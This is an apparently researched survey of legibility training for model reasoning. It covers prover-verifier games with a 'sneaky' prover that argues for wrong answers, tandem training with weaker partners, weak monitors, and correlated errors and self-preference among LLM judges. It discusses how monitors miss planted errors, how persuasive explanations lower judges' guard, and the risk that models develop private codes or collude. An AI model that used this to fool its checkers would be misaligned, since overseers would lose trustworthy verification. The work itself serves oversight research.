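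The wrong solutions in this test were the helpful author's own failed attempts, so the test measures how well people catch ordinary mistakes in this style of writing, not how often they would accept a solution written to deceive them. The only human evidence on deceptive solutions comes from a pilot study with ten contractors and a one-minute time limit. That pilot is the source of the decline in people's accuracy on the sneaky author's solutions, noted earlier. The paper's abstract presents this finding beside the main result as if the evidence for both were equally strong.

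The pilot ran for a month and showed all the contractors the rounds in order, so by the later rounds they had seen hundreds of easier solutions or grown tired. Practice would have raised their accuracy, and fatigue would have lowered it. Kirchner and colleagues say the study may be flawed for this reason. One would expect the decline in accuracy if flaws that fool a small model also fool people, but showing this would take a new study with the rounds in random order.

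The same doubt applies to a comparison that would otherwise support using the two roles. Kirchner and colleagues also trained an author with no role, rewarding it only for the verifier's score, and retrained the verifier on the results each round. The verifiers generally became harder to fool, but people showed no significant change in accuracy over three rounds of solutions. These human results come from the pilot, while those for the helpful author come from the larger study, which had a different time limit. The comparison is therefore not a fair one, and it does not establish that legibility for people depends on rewarding correctness as well as convincingness.

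### The legibility tax

Yegon Kim and Juho Lee report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the helpful author reached about 60% accuracy on the school problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. OpenAI reports that the game kept half of the improvement from training for correctness.

Kirchner and colleagues thought they might have overestimated the legibility tax. Their prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it, and text that helps a model reason may not be text that a small verifier can follow. They proposed letting one model solve the problem without having to make its working readable, and training another to turn that working into a readable proof. They also feared that training pressure on the working itself might teach a model to hide its intentions.

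Kim and Lee's decoupled game does this with a solver trained for accuracy alone. A second model, the translator, reads the solver's working and writes a proof that must end with the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, the translator also sees the correct answer and must argue for a different one. Kim and Lee drop the requirement that the proof's author solve every problem, so completeness means only that the verifier accepts the proof when the answer is correct. They prove that, again with the verifier leading, the game is in equilibrium exactly when the translator keeps the solver's answers and writes checkable proofs. This result again assumes that a perfect verifier is available.

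On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time, and its translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. An author trained in the ordinary game scored 22.3%, and the model that all of them started from scored 9.6%. The accuracy of the translated solutions is unsurprising because the translator's prompt contained the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. A translator that copied that answer would also have scored 57.0%, even if the rest of its solution made no sense.

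The gap between 57.0% and 22.3% does not isolate the tax either. In the ordinary game, the author wrote its proof without any private working, which Kim and Lee say could have been another main cause of its low accuracy. Their models, verifier loss and training algorithm also differed from those of Kirchner and colleagues. Kim and Lee ended the ordinary game in its fourth round, when the sneaky author could no longer match the helpful one's scores.

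So the case for the translator depends on whether its proofs are easier to check, and the evidence for that is thin. Kim and Lee ran no human study, but they report that the proofs generally became shorter and better structured over eight rounds. Their verifier had 1.5 billion parameters and the translator had 7 billion, but the verifier came from a newer model family, so the difference in size is weak evidence of which was better at mathematics. In a preliminary trial with a verifier of 0.5 billion parameters, they saw only limited improvement in legibility. This is consistent with the idea that a verifier can be too weak to guide an author, but they didn't investigate the cause.

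One of the paper's samples shows how a shorter proof can be harder to check. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The solver worked out 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, the honest translator wrote down the 42 and the 126 and gave the answer as 168. The sneaky translator wrote almost the same two steps but gave the answer as 126. Both left out the addition, so a reader has to do it to tell which answer is right. A verifier that can add 42 and 126 without seeing the step written out puts little pressure on the translator to include it, which is an argument for using a weaker verifier than this one.

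The translator must also write up the solver's wrong answers, which were 43% of the total. Kim and Lee's reward discourages the translator from making these write-ups persuasive. At a normalised score of 0.8, a proof that keeps the solver's answer earns +0.8 if the answer is correct and −0.8 if it is wrong. A proof that changes the answer earns −2, as does one with a below-average score. Kim and Lee do not report how often the verifier accepted the translator's proofs of wrong answers.

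### Whether a translated proof shows how the solver found the answer

Kim and Lee call a translator faithful if it keeps the solver's answer, which is weaker than the usual meaning of faithfulness. The translator's prompt told it to use the solver's reasoning, but the reward depended only on the final answer and the verifier's score. If the solver guessed, the translator could still earn full reward for a textbook derivation.

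Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure two properties of a model's reasoning. For causal importance, they cut the reasoning short at successive points and measure how much the probability of the model's final answer changes. For sufficiency, they remove the answer from the reasoning and ask another model to work it out, once with the question and once without. If the two results agree, the reasoning was enough on its own. A translated proof could score very well on sufficiency, but it has no causal importance for the solver's answer, because that answer was fixed before the translator began.

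Their experiments also bear on whether legibility has to reduce accuracy. When they trained a small model only for correct answers on 40 kinds of puzzle, causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. When they rewarded sufficiency alongside correctness, sufficiency rose, causal importance generally rose with it, and accuracy stayed about the same. The model reasoned and explained in one text, as Kirchner and colleagues' author model did, but without a visible loss of accuracy.

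That doesn't refute the earlier result. The reader in Yu and colleagues' experiment was GPT-4o-mini, a much stronger model than the 3-billion-parameter one writing the reasoning, and no sneaky prover was trying to fool it. The legibility tax may be small with a capable, unchallenged reader and large with a reader a thousandth of the writer's size. Nobody has yet measured the tax on one task while changing only the verifier's size, which would be the most useful experiment for a developer choosing that size.

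A reader who wants to know how the solver found its answer still has to read the solver's own working. Training for correctness made that working harder to read, and the decoupled game does not make it any easier.

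## Training with a weaker partner that must continue the solution

A small verifier can accept a solution that it couldn't continue. To require more than acceptance, developers can have a weak model write part of the solution. They then reward the author model only if the weak model can continue from what the author model has written.

West, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Tandem Training for Language Models*, call the stronger model the senior and its weaker partner the junior. They adapted the method from chess, where Hamade and colleagues had trained a program to win games alongside a weaker partner. They consider a text intelligible to the junior if the junior can take over at random points without making the solution fail, a property they call handoff robustness.

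Their example is the proof that the first *n* whole numbers add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2. A strong model might begin by defining a generating function, an infinite series whose coefficients encode the numbers. This approach is sound, but a partner that can't use generating functions will probably make a mistake when its turn comes. If the strong model instead begins by checking the case *n* = 1, as in a proof by induction, it gives the partner something it can continue.

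### A coin toss at every word

Tandem training changes only how the models produce the text that earns the reward.

1. The senior and the junior receive the same problem and see the same text so far.
2. Each proposes the next token, which is a word or part of a word.
3. When a new word begins, a fair coin decides whose proposal goes into the text. That model then finishes the word.
4. When the text is complete, a program compares its final answer with the known one and gives the whole text a single reward, whoever wrote which part.
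5. The training algorithm makes the senior more likely to produce successful texts. The junior never changes.

After training, the senior writes alone. It learned only from which joint texts succeeded, without style instructions or a list of words to avoid.

West and colleagues tested the method on grade-school word problems with two versions of Llama-2-7b, a small and already old model. The senior, which had been trained on the benchmark's own solutions, solved 39% of the test problems, while the junior, the general chat version, solved 24%. The senior had also learned the notation used in those solutions, which repeats each calculation inside double angle brackets, so 14/2 = 7 is written as "14/2 = «14/2=7»7".

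Before tandem training, 99% of the senior's answers contained the brackets. Within 20 updates to its weights, none did, and the senior still solved 33% of the problems on its own. When the researchers applied the same algorithm to texts that the senior wrote by itself, the brackets stayed in 99% of them, so the joint writing removed the brackets.

The senior's accuracy later settled at around 30%. Accuracy also fell when the senior trained alone, from 40% to 34%, so the partner was probably not the main cause. The basic algorithm discarded failed texts, and West and colleagues suspect that this shifted training towards easier problems. When they penalised failed texts and gave less weight to the junior's words, accuracy stayed at about 40% and the notation still disappeared.

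The senior may not have learned much about what its partner could follow. In the main experiments, it trained on every word of each successful text, including the half or so that the junior had written. The junior never used the brackets, so the senior could have dropped them partly by copying it. The brackets also weren't much of an obstacle to a reader, since they only repeat a sum.

The researchers also paired two copies of the chat model that worked in different languages. The senior usually switched to the junior's language within about 20 updates, but it used English in between, even when neither model had started in English. Texts that mixed two languages seemed to confuse the models, which often switched to English partway through and then succeeded more often. Training favours whatever common language works, even if people can't read it. The frozen junior guards against this because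 it can't learn a new code. West and colleagues warn that if both models were trained, they might develop a private code.

### Tandem training on competition mathematics

Developers now usually train reasoning models on much harder problems and let them write long chains of thought, with a program checking each final answer. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied tandem training in this setting to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a four-billion-parameter model. The junior was a frozen copy of the senior from before training, so the two began with equal ability and the gap grew as the senior improved. The algorithm adjusted the senior's weights using only the words the senior wrote, which removes the direct copying that makes the earlier result harder to interpret.

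To test the trained models, the researchers had the senior and the junior take turns writing one reasoning step at a time, with a blank line marking the end of each step. They compared the pair's score with the senior's score when it worked alone, counting a problem as solved if at least one of four attempts was right. They also measured how well the junior could predict the text the senior wrote alone, using the average negative log probability the junior gave each token. Lower numbers mean better prediction.

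| How the senior trained | Alone | With the junior | Share of solo score kept | Junior's surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, best version (step 200) | 55.56% | 52.40% | 94.3% | 0.129 |
| Ordinary training, stopped at step 120 | 53.14% | 50.60% | 95.2% | 0.114 |
| Ordinary training with a strong penalty for drifting from the junior | 50.15% | 49.15% | 98.0% | 0.114 |
| Tandem training (step 120) | 54.85% | 54.74% | 99.8% | 0.118 |

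The tandem senior's score hardly dropped when the junior wrote half of the steps. The percentages in the fourth column make the contrast look larger than the underlying scores do. With the junior present, those scores differ by 2.3 points, and each has a standard error of about 2 points. But a paired comparison on three of the four benchmarks makes chance an unlikely explanation for the difference. When the researchers chose the writer of each step at random instead of alternating strictly, the tandem senior still led, but by about half as much.

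The table suggests that penalising the senior whenever its word choices drift from the junior's is simpler than tandem training but doesn't have the same effect. The strong penalty made the text predictable but lowered solo accuracy by more than five points, and a weak penalty left both solo accuracy and the handoff loss roughly unchanged. Tandem training took 9.4 hours to reach its best version, compared with 7.8 for ordinary training.

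The results on predictability are less clear. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the tandem senior's text was only slightly more predictable to the junior than the best ordinary senior's. Its surprise was 0.118, compared with 0.129, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 89% and 88% for each token. Stopping ordinary training at step 120 made the text slightly more predictable still, because a senior that has trained less has also drifted less.

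On problems from the AIME, a difficult American contest for school students, the two seniors tied on surprise at 0.147. The overlap between the junior's and senior's next-token predictions was still higher after tandem training, at 96.9% against 95.4%. Overlap compares everything the two models might have written next, while surprise depends on the token the senior wrote, so a few very unlikely tokens could have produced the tie.

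The AIME was also where tandem training helped the pair most, by 6.6 points with eight attempts per problem. A junior model can evidently get better at continuing a text even when its average surprise at the text doesn't fall. A developer who measured the junior's surprise as an easier substitute for the handoff test would have missed the largest gain in the study.

Ordinary training led the senior to use more headings, bold labels and horizontal rules, while tandem training led to more phrases that connect one step to the next, such as "That is" and "This gives". The junior's surprise fell mainly at steps that depend on earlier ones, like "So *L* = 3 works", and hardly at all at steps that make sense alone.

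### How a senior can keep the junior out

The handoff points matter because the senior's writing can determine when they occur. If the coin were tossed only at the end of a sentence, a senior that is better at mathematics than the junior would earn more reward by avoiding full stops, because it would write more of the text itself. It could join its steps with commas and semicolons and finish the solution in one sentence. The schedule would then amount to ordinary training, with no pressure to suit the junior.

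Jiao and colleagues chose words for this reason. A model can hardly write English without starting new words, and a handoff inside a word would split it before it meant anything. But a long formula may contain no new word for dozens of tokens, so the researchers tossed the coin again whenever 32 tokens had passed without a word boundary. They could safely use whole steps in the later tests because the senior was no longer learning from the outcome.

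They also warn that a successful joint solution does not show that the junior understands the senior's reasoning. The senior may have done the hard parts on its turns, one may have corrected the other's mistakes, or the junior may have worked out much of the answer itself.

A useful control is to test how well the partner does without the reasoning. *The Handoff Tax* (2026), a study of coding agents, includes such a condition. One model starts a programming task, and another takes over with the original instructions and the files as they stand, but none of the first model's reasoning. If a partner did as well this way as with the full record, the record would have contributed nothing.

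### Handing over only once

Tandem training needs both models to run at every token. The continuation test that Lee and colleagues used as a training reward, described earlier, needs only one handoff, to a second model called the receiver. The reward is

R = *a* · R_answer + R_format + *t* · R_transfer,

where R_answer depends on the author's own answer, R_transfer, the transfer reward, depends on the receiver's, and R_format rewards a properly laid-out response.

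In the main experiments *a* was 0.1 and *t* was 1. Leaving format aside, an author that gets the answer right earns 0.1 if its receiver fails to reach the right answer, while an author that gets the answer wrong earns 1 if its receiver still reaches the right one. This weighting gave the best majority answers of those that Lee and colleagues tried.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B with three different receivers and tested it without any receiver on MATH-500.

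| Receiver in training | Accuracy of a single attempt | Accuracy of the most common answer in 64 |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 76.2% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 77.6% | 82.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 77.0% | 84.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.0% | 82.0% |

The paper's abstract reports a gain of 3.6 points over 64 attempts, but that is the gain over 16 attempts, and the gain over 64 is 2.0. With the larger Qwen receiver, accuracy on single attempts also rose from 89.4% to 92.0% on grade-school problems, from 33.0% to 34.8% on graduate-level science questions, and from 11.6% to 14.8% on the AIME, which had only 30 problems. Each training step used about 7% more compute with the receiver, but the author model needed far fewer steps, so it matched the accuracy of ordinary training with less than half the total compute.

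The gains didn't appear everywhere. When Lee and colleagues trained a Llama author with a smaller Llama receiver, the accuracy of the most common answer among 64 attempts rose from 59.8% to 63.4%. But single attempts were right 45.0% of the time, against 50.0% after ordinary training, so someone who asks the model a question once would be worse off.

The Llama receiver in the table was about as large as the better Qwen receiver, yet pairing it with a Qwen author left the author slightly worse than ordinary training did. *Reasoning Relay* (2025), which tested models on one another's unfinished mathematics without training them, likewise found that handoffs went more smoothly within a family of models than between families. The Llama result is the more worrying one for anyone who wants the text to suit people, because some of what a receiver from the author's own family rewards may be the family's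 habits of phrasing, which human readers don't share.

### Measuring how much a weak reader gains

The same test can compare models trained without a partner. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) uses it to define a strong model's *transfer utility*. A weak model reads the first *x*% of the strong model's reasoning on each problem the strong model has solved, then finishes the solution. Transfer utility is the average of μ(*x*), the share of problems the weak model gets right, over *x* = 2, 4, …, 100.

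Two strong models can score very differently even if their full solutions always lead the weak reader to the answer. If the reader always fails until it has seen half of the first model's solution, or the last line of the second's, and always succeeds after that, the first model scores about 50% and the second close to zero. A high score therefore requires useful results early in the solution.

Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models on competition mathematics, law-school logic puzzles and graduate-level science. The weak readers were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B, with about one billion. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, at 81%, but ranked 11th for transfer utility. OpenReasoning-32B ranked eighth for accuracy but second for transfer utility.

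Across models and subjects, the correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.39. More accurate models tended to have lower transfer utility, but there were many exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking, for example, ranked third for accuracy and first for transfer utility. The researchers report a narrow margin of error, from −0.42 to −0.36, but they calculated it by resampling texts from the same 12 models, so a different dozen could give a quite different figure.

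Length had a stronger relationship with transfer utility, at +0.68. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 581 tokens per mathematics problem and Kimi-K2-Thinking averaged 2,164. A model that compresses its reasoning leaves out steps that a weak reader needs, so the measure is meant to capture some of this relationship. But the first half of a long text contains more words than the first half of a short one. When the researchers removed the effect of length, the new ranking resembled the old one fairly well across all subjects together (+0.73) but only loosely in mathematics (+0.41) and science (+0.44).

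They also removed every opening that already contained the answer. The ranking stayed mostly the same, but Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from first to sixth in mathematics and from second to ninth in science, so its high ranks came partly from stating answers early. GPT-OSS-120B fell to last in both subjects, so its low rank wasn't due to revealing answers less often than the other models.

The rankings hardly depended on which weak model was the reader. Rankings from Phi and Llama correlated at 0.80 in mathematics, 0.93 in logic and 0.96 in science, and a third reader, OLMo-3-7B, gave a similar order. Even the far more capable Llama-3.3-70B agreed with Phi at 0.92 on a sample of the mathematics. Model family still had some influence, as in the training experiments. When the reader was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, author models built on Qwen moved up by an average of two places in mathematics.

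### From continuing to checking

A solution that is easy to continue would be more valuable if a weak model could also use it to catch mistakes. Roytburg and colleagues gave weak monitors whole solutions and asked whether the reasoning was correct. Some of the wrong solutions were the models' own failed attempts at problems that most of the models got wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro created others by inserting one plausible error into a correct solution and carrying it through to the answer.

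They scored the monitors on precision, the share of rejected solutions that were wrong, and recall, the share of wrong solutions that the monitor rejected. The false acceptance rate is one minus recall. The table gives the correlation, across 11 authors, between an author's transfer utility and Phi's performance on its solutions when the errors were inserted.

| Subject | Precision | Precision, with length removed | Recall |
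|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.90 | +0.84 | +0.62 |
| Logic | +0.82 | +0.73 | −0.32 |
| Graduate science | +0.77 | −0.09 | −0.36 |

In mathematics the link is strong. It also held for the models' natural errors, though the evidence was weaker once the researchers controlled for length. Phi accepted 27% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's own wrong solutions and 65% of GPT-OSS-120B's. The two models had failed on somewhat different problems, which may explain part of the gap. With inserted errors, Phi accepted 12% and 23%, respectively.

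In logic, Phi raised fewer false alarms when reading solutions from models with high transfer utility, but it was no better at finding their mistakes. The correlation of −0.32 is small enough to be chance, and Phi missed more than half of the inserted errors whichever model wrote the solution. Fewer false alarms don't help a developer worried about soundness, which depends on catching errors.

In science, the apparent link disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. They attribute this to facts that the reader lacks. Suppose the question is how much of a sample of iodine-131 remains after 24 days. A good solution states that the half-life is 8 days, and a weak reader who takes over there can halve the sample three times and correctly answer one eighth. The solution is easy to continue because it supplies the fact the reader lacked.

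Now suppose the author gives the half-life as 12 days instead. The reader halves the sample twice and gets a quarter, and every step follows. However clear the solution is, a checker who doesn't know the half-life can't tell that it's wrong, because nothing else on the page contradicts the false number. In mathematics, a checker can often redo the suspect step from what is already on the page. Phi's verdicts on science scored 54% to 57%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

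Even in mathematics, the result did not hold for the weakest monitor, Llama-3.2-1B. It caught fewer inserted errors in solutions by authors with higher transfer utility (a correlation of −0.75), and its verdicts were worse than chance. Yet when it was used to finish solutions instead, it ranked the authors much as Phi did. A model can therefore show which texts are easy to continue and still be useless for checking them, much as the smallest verifiers were in the prover-verifier game.

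These monitoring results are all correlations among models not trained for transfer. Training a model to raise its transfer utility might make its mistakes easier to catch, but it might only teach the model to state its answers sooner. Roytburg and colleagues tested no human readers, so applying the results to people is also a guess.

### A partner that never has to refuse

Training with a weaker partner that must finish the solution pushes the author to use vocabulary they share and to write down the steps the partner can't supply. It pushes the author much less to expose its own errors, since the partner may fix them without flagging them.

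These training methods don't involve deliberate deception. The senior is rewarded only when the joint answer matches ground truth, so it gains nothing by misleading the junior. The junior therefore never meets anything like the sneaky prover in the prover-verifier game. It also has to continue whatever it receives and cannot reject it. West and colleagues acknowledge that text that is easier to continue could also be more persuasive or help AI systems collude.

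A partner can also continue a solution without knowing which steps produced the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured a step's importance by how much including it changed the chance that the model writing the solution would succeed. They then trained a model to judge importance from the text. Its judgments improved considerably on incorrect solutions but remained far from perfect on correct ones, so readable reasoning only partly reveals which steps mattered.

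The inserted errors in the monitoring study are the closest thing here to an attack, but Gemini wrote them without feedback from the monitor. A harder test would freeze the junior and train a new senior to lead it to a chosen wrong answer. If the junior continued an incorrect partial solution as readily as a correct one, the developer would know that it had learned to write for a cooperative partner and would need a different audience to do the checking.

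## Using a model of equal ability as the audience

A weak reader who doesn't know the half-life of iodine-131 can't tell when a solution gets it wrong. A model as capable as the author is more likely to have learned the correct value. It can also follow hard steps, so the author doesn't have to simplify them and may avoid the legibility tax. Using this model costs much less than using an expert, but far more per word than using a small verifier.

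But if the author got the half-life wrong, a similar model may well accept the same wrong figure. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models check their own solutions, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families, on nine sets of problems ranging from Sudoku to graduate-level science. They measured each checker by its gain, the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. In the first worked example, 80% of all explanations and 97.4% of accepted ones were correct, so the gain is 17.4 points.

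Models that were better at solving problems were also more accurate checkers overall. But they accepted more wrong solutions written by themselves or by models in their own family, and slightly fewer from other families. The stronger families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, gained almost nothing from checking their own work. They may already have found the errors they could find, since phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% and 73% of their solutions. Gains were also smaller on factual questions than in mathematics and logic.

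### What two readers miss together

Suppose two readers each miss 10% of flawed explanations. If their misses are independent, both readers miss only 1%. If they miss exactly the same ones, both miss 10%, and the second reader adds nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the cases in between:

joint misses = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)),

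where p₁ and p₂ are the two readers' miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With both rates at 10%, this comes to 1% plus 9% times ρ, so a correlation of 0.4 makes the joint rate 4.6%.

Measuring how alike two models are takes some care, because two very accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure they call CAPA, short for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

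κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If two independent models each get 80 of 100 four-option questions right, they would be expected to both be right on 64 and both wrong on 4. They would choose the same wrong option on about a third of those 4, which brings the expected agreement to 65.3 questions. If the models actually agree on 75, κ is the 9.7 agreements above that expectation divided by the 34.7 possible, or 0.28. A κ of 0 means that the models agree no more than expected by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. The full version uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so a narrow preference counts for less than a firm one.

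Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the link remained for all nine after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

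Better models also make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each one with models from other developers in its group, and found that similarity rose with accuracy. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same trend among 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, even after accounting for developer and, where they had the data, size and architecture. On the smaller leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses.

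Those models are old, but newer results don't suggest the problem has gone away. In a test of legal knowledge, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Faulty answer keys may explain some of this overlap, since two accurate models will both "fail" a question whose key is wrong.

### Judges that favour their own work

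Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers more favourably than they deserve. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested for it on a task with objective answers. Judges predicted whether a piece of code would pass a given test, and the researchers ran the code to check. They then divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failing code by the rate at which it wrongly passed failing code from unrelated models.

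Most judges had a ratio above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20. No rate can exceed 100%, so GPT-5 must have wrongly passed at most about 5% of the unrelated models' failures, and this low rate is part of why its ratio is so high. The ratio may not reflect favouritism. A model that misreads a programming problem and writes code for the wrong task may misread the problem again when it judges the code. On a test of whether answers followed simple instructions, such as using no commas, most ratios were close to 1 and only two were clearly above it.

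Hiding the author's name does little to reduce a judge's bias towards its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, judges ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did, and concealing who wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports a different result for judges that scored selections instead of prose and so had no writing style to recognise. Their self-preference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, but labelling a selection as the judge's own or another's brought bias back. Because explanations are prose, the medical result is probably the better guide for a developer who uses a copy of the author as the audience.

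### Agreement without truth

A developer without ground truth might take agreement among readers as a sign that an explanation is good. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) tested how reliable this sign is, using five models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.

1. One model writes its chain of thought for a problem.
2. A separate model deletes any statement of the final answer.
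3. The researchers put the remaining text where a second model's own reasoning would go, and that model gives an answer.

Consistency is the share of cases in which different models reach the same answer. On 100 medical calculations, it rose from 25% to as much as 66% when the models shared their reasoning. On a more general task, working out an instruction from examples of its use, it rose from 54% to 62%. The higher figure came from reasoning that several models had written together. At each step, they proposed short candidate sentences, and another model picked the one it rated most likely.

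Accuracy on the medical problems rose much less. With no reasoning, the five models averaged 29%, and the best shared reasoning raised that to 40%. Some of the extra agreement was on the same wrong answer, even though the text no longer stated an answer. A model's accuracy could rise or fall a great deal depending on which model's reasoning it received. OpenThinker-7B went from 18% to 44% with reasoning from GPT-OSS-20B, while GPT-OSS-20B fell from 45% to 26% with reasoning from OpenThinker-7B. The stronger model followed the weaker one's reasoning to wrong answers it would often have avoided alone.

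Pal and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train two small models on the medical problems, rewarding correct answers. They then gave each model's reasoning to the same five readers.

| Author of the reasoning | Author's own accuracy | Readers' accuracy | Readers' consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11% → 18% | 30% → 29% | 11% → 39% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12% → 45% | 25% → 44% | 25% → 46% |

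The Llama model's reasoning became more useful to readers and led them to agree more often. The DeepSeek model's reasoning led readers to the same answer more than three times as often but made them no more accurate. A developer who tracked only agreement would have counted both as successes. Neither model was rewarded for making readers agree, and such a reward would presumably widen the gap between agreement and accuracy.

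In a small human study, 15 researchers in computer science or healthcare rated reasoning from four sources for clarity, ease of following and their confidence that they had understood it, and also ranked the sources. Sources that led the model readers to more consistent answers got better ratings, and consistency predicted the ratings better than accuracy did. But the model readers' accuracy was nearly the same for all four sources, between 38% and 40%, so it could hardly have predicted the ratings. The participants gave only opinions, and many lacked the medical knowledge to use the reasoning on a problem, so the study can't show whether consistent reasoning helps people get the right answer.

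### How an explanation lowers the bar

A reader of equal ability can often judge an answer without an explanation, so researchers can measure what the explanation adds. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* with 14 models that can read both images and text. Each model saw a picture, a question about it and a proposed answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers kept the answer fixed and changed only the accompanying text.

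| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 76.7% |
| Plain justification | 70.3% | 87.4% |
| Chain of thought | 71.4% | 88.3% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 70.1% | 87.4% |

The explanations made the judges more willing to accept answers, both right and wrong, but on average no better or worse at telling them apart. Their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would hardly have noticed that false acceptance had risen by about 13 points.

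The choice of persuasive technique made no difference on average. The researchers tried 41 techniques, including threats and appeals packed with information. Ordinary support for the answer was enough to lower the bar, and the more obviously rhetorical techniques lowered it no further than the others did.

Two controls help show that the content of the support matters. When the text was generic filler that could have accompanied any answer, judges became slightly more likely to reject answers. When it was a chain of thought from a different question in the same field, all 14 judges became much more likely to reject answers, and they rejected 30.7 percentage points more of the correct ones. So the judges read the text and noticed when it didn't fit the question, but they often failed to check a fitting explanation against the picture.

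Stronger judges resisted persuasive explanations better, but not reliably. The eight open-weight models rejected wrong answers about 20 percentage points less often when an explanation came with them. The rejection rate fell by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary models and rose for the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, though Luna was still misled on a second set of images. Knowing the answer didn't fully protect a judge either. On a set of easy questions that the judges answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive explanations raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 16% to 23%.

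The study also contains weak evidence that models from the same developer may share mistakes, even without persuasion. GPT-5.4 mini wrote all the proposed answers in the main test. As a judge, before it was given any explanation, it accepted 82% of the wrong ones, more than any other model. Luna, from the same developer, came second with 72%. Because only one model wrote the answers, this pattern could be a coincidence.

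A developer can reduce the effect by having the reader solve the problem before seeing the explanation. Cai and colleagues found that this raised the rejection of wrong answers by 13% relative to judging with explanations alone, and that telling judges to be conservative raised it by 25%. The results varied a lot between models, and the conservative instruction slightly backfired for one judge. None of the explanations came from an author trained against these judges, and such training could well make the problem worse.

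### Shorthand between relatives

As with the Qwen receivers, a reader from the same model family as the writer may reward habits of phrasing that people don't share. Such habits might also explain why Kirchner and colleagues got illegible solutions with an equal-sized verifier, though the models there might simply not have needed the missing steps.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence of such familiarity. Models from four open-weight families judged pairs of answers, but never their own. Each family's answers got between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. Judges also predicted text from their own family better, giving each token about twice the probability they gave to tokens from other families. Controlling for this difference shrank the family effect by 61%, which suggests,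 but doesn't establish, that familiar wording causes part of it.

Text that is familiar to one model family can still be clear to others. In Pal and colleagues' experiment, at least three of the five models were built on Qwen, yet reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B helped the five readers at least as much as reasoning from any of the others. This is some evidence against a private shorthand within families when models haven't been trained to write for a reader from their own family. To check whether such training produces one, a developer could give the explanations to two models of similar ability, one from the writer's family and one from outside it. If only the model from the same family kept getting better at using the explanations, the writer would probably have learned to write in a way that people can't understand either.

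### Readers from other families and mixed panels

An outside reader is the obvious remedy for self-preference and shorthand, and Lu and colleagues found the largest gains when the checker came from another model family. But even among checkers from other families, those whose own solutions resembled the author model's accepted more wrong answers. It therefore makes sense to choose a reader for its low measured similarity to the author model rather than for its brand.

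Gorbett and colleagues found less encouraging results. They had 15 open-weight models judge fixed claims as true or false, mostly by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on each model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

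The formula for joint misses shows why the benefit is so small. For two readers who each miss 10%, cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers their joint misses from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving one reader's miss rate instead lowers them to 2.9%. A less accurate reader from another family can therefore be a worse choice than a good one from the same family. The two studies don't contradict each other, because none of Gorbett's models had written the claims they judged. Choosing a reader from another family may matter most when the alternative is a reader from the author's own family.

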